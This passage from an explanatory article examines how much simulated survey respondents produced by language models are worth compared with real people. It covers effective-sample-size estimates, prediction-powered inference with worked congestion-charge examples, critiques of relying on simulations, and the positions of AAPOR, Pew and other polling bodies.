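Only the smallest sample gives a range that includes the true 40 percent. A random sample of six real residents has a typical error of √(0.4 × 0.6/6), or 20 points, the same as the simulation's error, so the 10,000 simulated residents are about as accurate on this question as six real ones. On Verasight's zoning question, where the model overstated support by 31 points, the same calculation gives two people.

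### How many people a model is worth

Nobody can do that calculation for a new question, because it uses the true percentage. Huang and colleagues estimate a model's worth from older questions of a similar kind:

1. They collect human results for many questions and have the model answer each one many times.
2. From the first k simulated answers to each question, they calculate a range for the human result. They widen it as if it came from only k/2 answers.
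3. They count how often the ranges miss the human results.
4. They increase k until the misses become too frequent, and keep the largest k before that point.

Half of that k is the number of human respondents the model is worth. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys, the highest of the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer. A poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

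*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* measures worth differently, by comparing a model's average squared error with that of a random sample, so its figures aren't directly comparable. Sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 people on 961 questions from older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better, so the higher figures don't mean that new questions are easier. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on General Social Survey questions but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes, which suggests that it had memorized some published results.

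The errors behind these averages are uneven. The best model beat 23 people on three-quarters of the older questions, but half of its squared error came from the tenth of the questions where it did worst.

A pollster can add a model worth r people to a real sample of n by counting its prediction as r extra answers. Averaged over many questions, the result is as accurate as a survey of n + r people. On a single question it may be worse than the human sample alone. If 42 of 100 residents accept the charge and a model worth 23 people predicts 60 percent, the pooled estimate is

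(100 × 42 + 23 × 60)/123 = 45.4 percent,

which is further from the true 40 percent.

Human results can help more if the researcher puts them in the prompt. On questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people without any, 38 with the real results of three other questions from the same survey, and 50 with the results of half the survey. Combining it with all twelve other models tested on this poll raised its worth to only 33. Recent results from other pollsters hardly helped either.

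The improvement was largest for subgroups. When Claude Fable 5.2 was given the real overall result for a question, its estimates for groups such as young adults went from being as accurate as a survey of 27 group members to as accurate as a survey of 163. The model tends to make similar errors for a group and for the whole population, so the real overall result also shows much of its error for the group. For the congestion charge, the city could survey residents as a whole and have a model estimate the differences between age groups.

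Asking people every question still works better than leaving some questions entirely to the model. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people everything and pooling their answers with the model's was equivalent to interviewing 81 people. Asking 100 people half of the questions and simulating the other half was equivalent to interviewing 72. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to divide human respondents among questions before a survey begins.

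### Prediction-powered inference

Pooling leaves some of the model's bias in the result. A method called prediction-powered inference instead uses the human sample to estimate the bias and remove it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the basic formula:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here f(X) is the simulated answer for someone with traits X. The first term is the average simulated answer over N personas, which might come from census records. The second term is the average gap between a person's real answer Y and the model's simulated answer for that person, over the n people the pollster has surveyed.

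Suppose 42 percent of 500 randomly chosen residents accept the charge. The model, answering for the same 500 people, accepts it 63 percent of the time. For 10,000 personas that match the city's population, it accepts it 60 percent of the time. The estimate is

60 + (42 − 63) = 39 percent.

If the model had been ten points more favourable throughout, the estimate would be 70 + (42 − 73), which is still 39. A bias of any size cancels if it affects both sets of simulated answers equally.

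If the sum is rewritten as 42 + (60 − 63), the level of support, 42, comes from people, and the model only adjusts for chance in who was sampled. Its answers suggest that the 500 residents happen to include too many people of the kind who accept such charges, perhaps cyclists, so the formula lowers the human result by three points.

If the model predicts individuals badly, the adjustment is mostly noise. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a version that gives it a weight λ:

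estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for all personas)

With λ = 0, the pollster ignores the model, and with λ = 1, this is the basic formula. Researchers choose λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. Write ρ for the correlation between simulated and human answers for the same people. With the best λ and far more simulated answers than human ones, n people count for about

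n/(1 − ρ²)

The table shows the effective sample size of 1,000 human respondents when their answers are combined with simulated ones. The middle column assumes that simulated answers vary as much as human ones, so the basic formula gives n/(2(1 − ρ)).

| ρ | Basic formula, λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 625 | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 1,667 | 1,961 |
| 0.9 | 5,000 | 5,263 |

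A correlation (ρ) of 0.7 between simulated and human answers nearly doubles the effective sample size, while 0.2, the average for Peng and colleagues' digital twins, adds only 4 percent. If the model has no relevant data, ρ is zero and the best weight for the simulated answers is also zero. Using the basic formula in that case would lose as much precision as discarding half of the human sample.

The personas and the human sample must represent the same population. If people who drive to work refuse to take the survey, the 42 percent is biased, and the correction carries that bias into the estimate. Very small samples or subgroups can also make the correction unstable. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal minimum number of people, because the number needed depends on things like the response rate, how much answers vary and which subgroup the researcher is studying.

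### How much the correction saves

So far, the gains have been small. Wei and Zhu tested the basic formula on 37 opinion questions and 46 health questions from large American surveys, drawing the personas for each survey from more than three million census records. The best language models increased the effective sample size by an average of 2.8 percent for opinions and 2.6 percent for health. Statistical programs trained on earlier years of the same surveys did better, at 7.5 and 12.2 percent.

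Statistical programs that predict survey answers need past answers to the same question, and a new question has none. A language model may therefore be the best predictor available for a new question. When GPT-5 mini predicted how people rated their own health, its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, and a statistical program needed answers from nearly 1,000 people to match that. But self-rated health is closely tied to age and income, and the model may do worse on a new policy question if the answers are less closely tied to them.

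*The mixed subjects design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) uses the same method to plan studies. Before collecting data, a researcher estimates ρ and calculates which mix of human and simulated participants gives the most precision for the money. Suppose a human answer costs $3, a simulated one costs a cent, and the budget is $3,000. The researcher can survey 1,000 people, or survey 900 and buy 30,000 simulated answers, including one for each of the 900. If ρ is 0.35, the mixed study is as precise as a survey of 1,021 people. If ρ is 0.2, it is only as precise as a survey of 936, so surveying 1,000 people is the better choice.

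In their test, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, the combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applied the correction to two large surveys using 100 human responses, and Hullman and colleagues report gains of up to 14 percent.

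Better models might raise these figures, but the inconsistency of people's answers limits them too. Converse found that many people change their answers when asked again, and no model can predict the random part of an answer. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the bias reliably would be just as happy with the human data alone. For a sample of 1,000 and a gain of 3 percent, the answer is probably yes. A gain of 13 percent could be worth having in a large health survey, where each interview is expensive.

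### Can past success vouch for the next question?

Many companies skip the correction. They show that a simulation matched people on some questions, then use it alone on others. Chris Chapman, a psychologist who has done user research at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, argues in *Synthetic Survey Data?* (2026) that nobody can prove in advance that a simulation will work on the next question, because the possible questions are endless and the world keeps changing. Each comparison with human answers is a sample of one. Researchers could check every project against human data, but then they could simply use those data instead. Chapman made this argument in a webinar for Sawtooth Software, which sells tools for surveying people.

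Verasight's first test supports him. A company that saw GPT-4o mini do well on Trump's approval rating would have had no warning of its large error on zoning. Even high accuracy on the right kind of question may not be enough. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model classified 90 percent of cases correctly. But an analysis of its labels was off by about 30 percent, and the analysis's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. This can happen when the model's errors are correlated with a variable in the analysis, such as party.

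A researcher can define a set of questions and test a random selection, so Chapman's "sample of one" goes too far. If a model comes within five points of the human result on all 20 questions tested, we can be 95 percent confident that it would miss by more than five points on fewer than 14 percent of the whole set (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* includes a similar check, in which the researchers fixed their method before applying it to the next two reports of the weekly poll. The best model was worth 33 people, close to the earlier 31.

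That reasoning applies only to questions from the same set. Weekly questions about politicians resemble each other, but a city's first question about a congestion charge may not belong to any set that anyone has tested the model on. Chapman's argument is strongest for these new questions, which are often the ones clients most want answered.

A researcher can test a simulated percentage against human answers by treating it as a fixed guess and using a random sample of people to estimate how far off it is. Prediction-powered inference likewise requires only the human sample to be random. He is therefore less convincing when he argues that statistical tests can't compare simulated answers with human ones because simulated answers aren't a random sample of anything.

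Whether checking defeats the purpose of simulating depends on the accuracy required. A random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it can reveal a 20-point error. Showing that a simulation is within 3 points of the truth takes about 1,070 people, even if the simulated and human results match exactly, and a survey that large makes the simulation unnecessary.

Defenders of simulation mostly recommend it for limited uses. *Opportunities and risks of LLMs in survey research* (Rothschild, Brand and colleagues, 2024) suggests using simulated answers for pilot tests, for choosing whom to survey and for preparing the analysis, but not as replacements for people. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), would let a political party use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not to decide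 on an alliance or to learn how voters make sense of politics.

In Sawtooth Software's *Why Synthetic Survey Data Isn't Real Data* (2026), Chapman replies that random answers are better for pilot tests because they reach every branch of a questionnaire without adding bias. He is right when the pilot is meant to find faults in the questionnaire's software, but random answers can't suggest which of two messages people will prefer.

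Simulations can fail at screening ideas as well. In Cui, Li and Zhou's replications, GPT-4 produced a significant effect 76 percent of the time when the effect was real and 72 percent of the time when it was absent. Suppose 10 of 100 messages work, and a company keeps those with a significant simulated effect. At GPT-4's rates, it keeps about 8 that work and 65 that don't, so the share that work rises only from 10 to about 10.5 percent. Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that ranking the messages by predicted effect could do better.

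Stating a simulation's limits is enough for some decisions, if those limits are realistic. A one-point margin of error based on 10,000 simulated answers is unrealistic. A company could instead report that its model has been about as accurate on similar questions as a random sample of 23 people, with a typical error of about 10 points and some far larger errors. Chapman argues that a client who can tolerate an error of 22 points could get a better answer from a small study of real people. The simulation may still be cheaper, because even a few dozen people are hard to recruit at random, but a small study lets people raise objections that no one had thought to simulate.

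### What professional bodies and pollsters allow

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) restricts what researchers may call simulated answers but doesn't ban them. Under its *Code of Ethics* (2026), simulated respondents are not research participants, and researchers must identify any they include in a study of public opinion. The words "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come mainly from people, so AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership* (2026) says researchers should not use them for AI-generated data alone. A human survey corrected with simulated answers could presumably still be called a survey if the researchers disclosed the method. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI's role at every stage of survey work for an AAPOR task force, which also developed a disclosure tool.

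The Insights Association, which represents American market researchers, has a similar emphasis. In *Code in Action*, Courtright, a member of its standards committee, asks for deliberate and transparent use, and says the aim is neither to slow innovation nor to endorse it uncritically.

Some pollsters go further than these rules. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion, although its researchers may use AI to write code or sort written answers into categories. Courtney Kennedy, who heads Pew's work on methods, says in the Pew Research Center interview that Pew's tests of simulated respondents are for learning only. She thinks AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but she considers asking real people to be the point of polling, so a more accurate model would not meet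 her objection.

Verian's *What is "Synthetic Sample"* takes a similar position on social research, especially research that informs public policy or democratic decisions. FiftyPlusOne leaves simulated polls out of its averages because averaging relies on different pollsters making partly different mistakes, and on each poll having a measurable uncertainty based on a number of real respondents. The tests of combined models support this policy, since sixteen models together were worth 25 people and the best one alone was worth 23.

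Other organisations are exploring the technology. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, stresses the need for high-quality human data in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. But the August programme of JSM (2026), a statistics conference, lists a talk co-written by NORC's Leah Christian on combining simulated respondents with randomly recruited human panels. Morris and colleagues report that Gallup has begun to research whether digital twins could work for its business.
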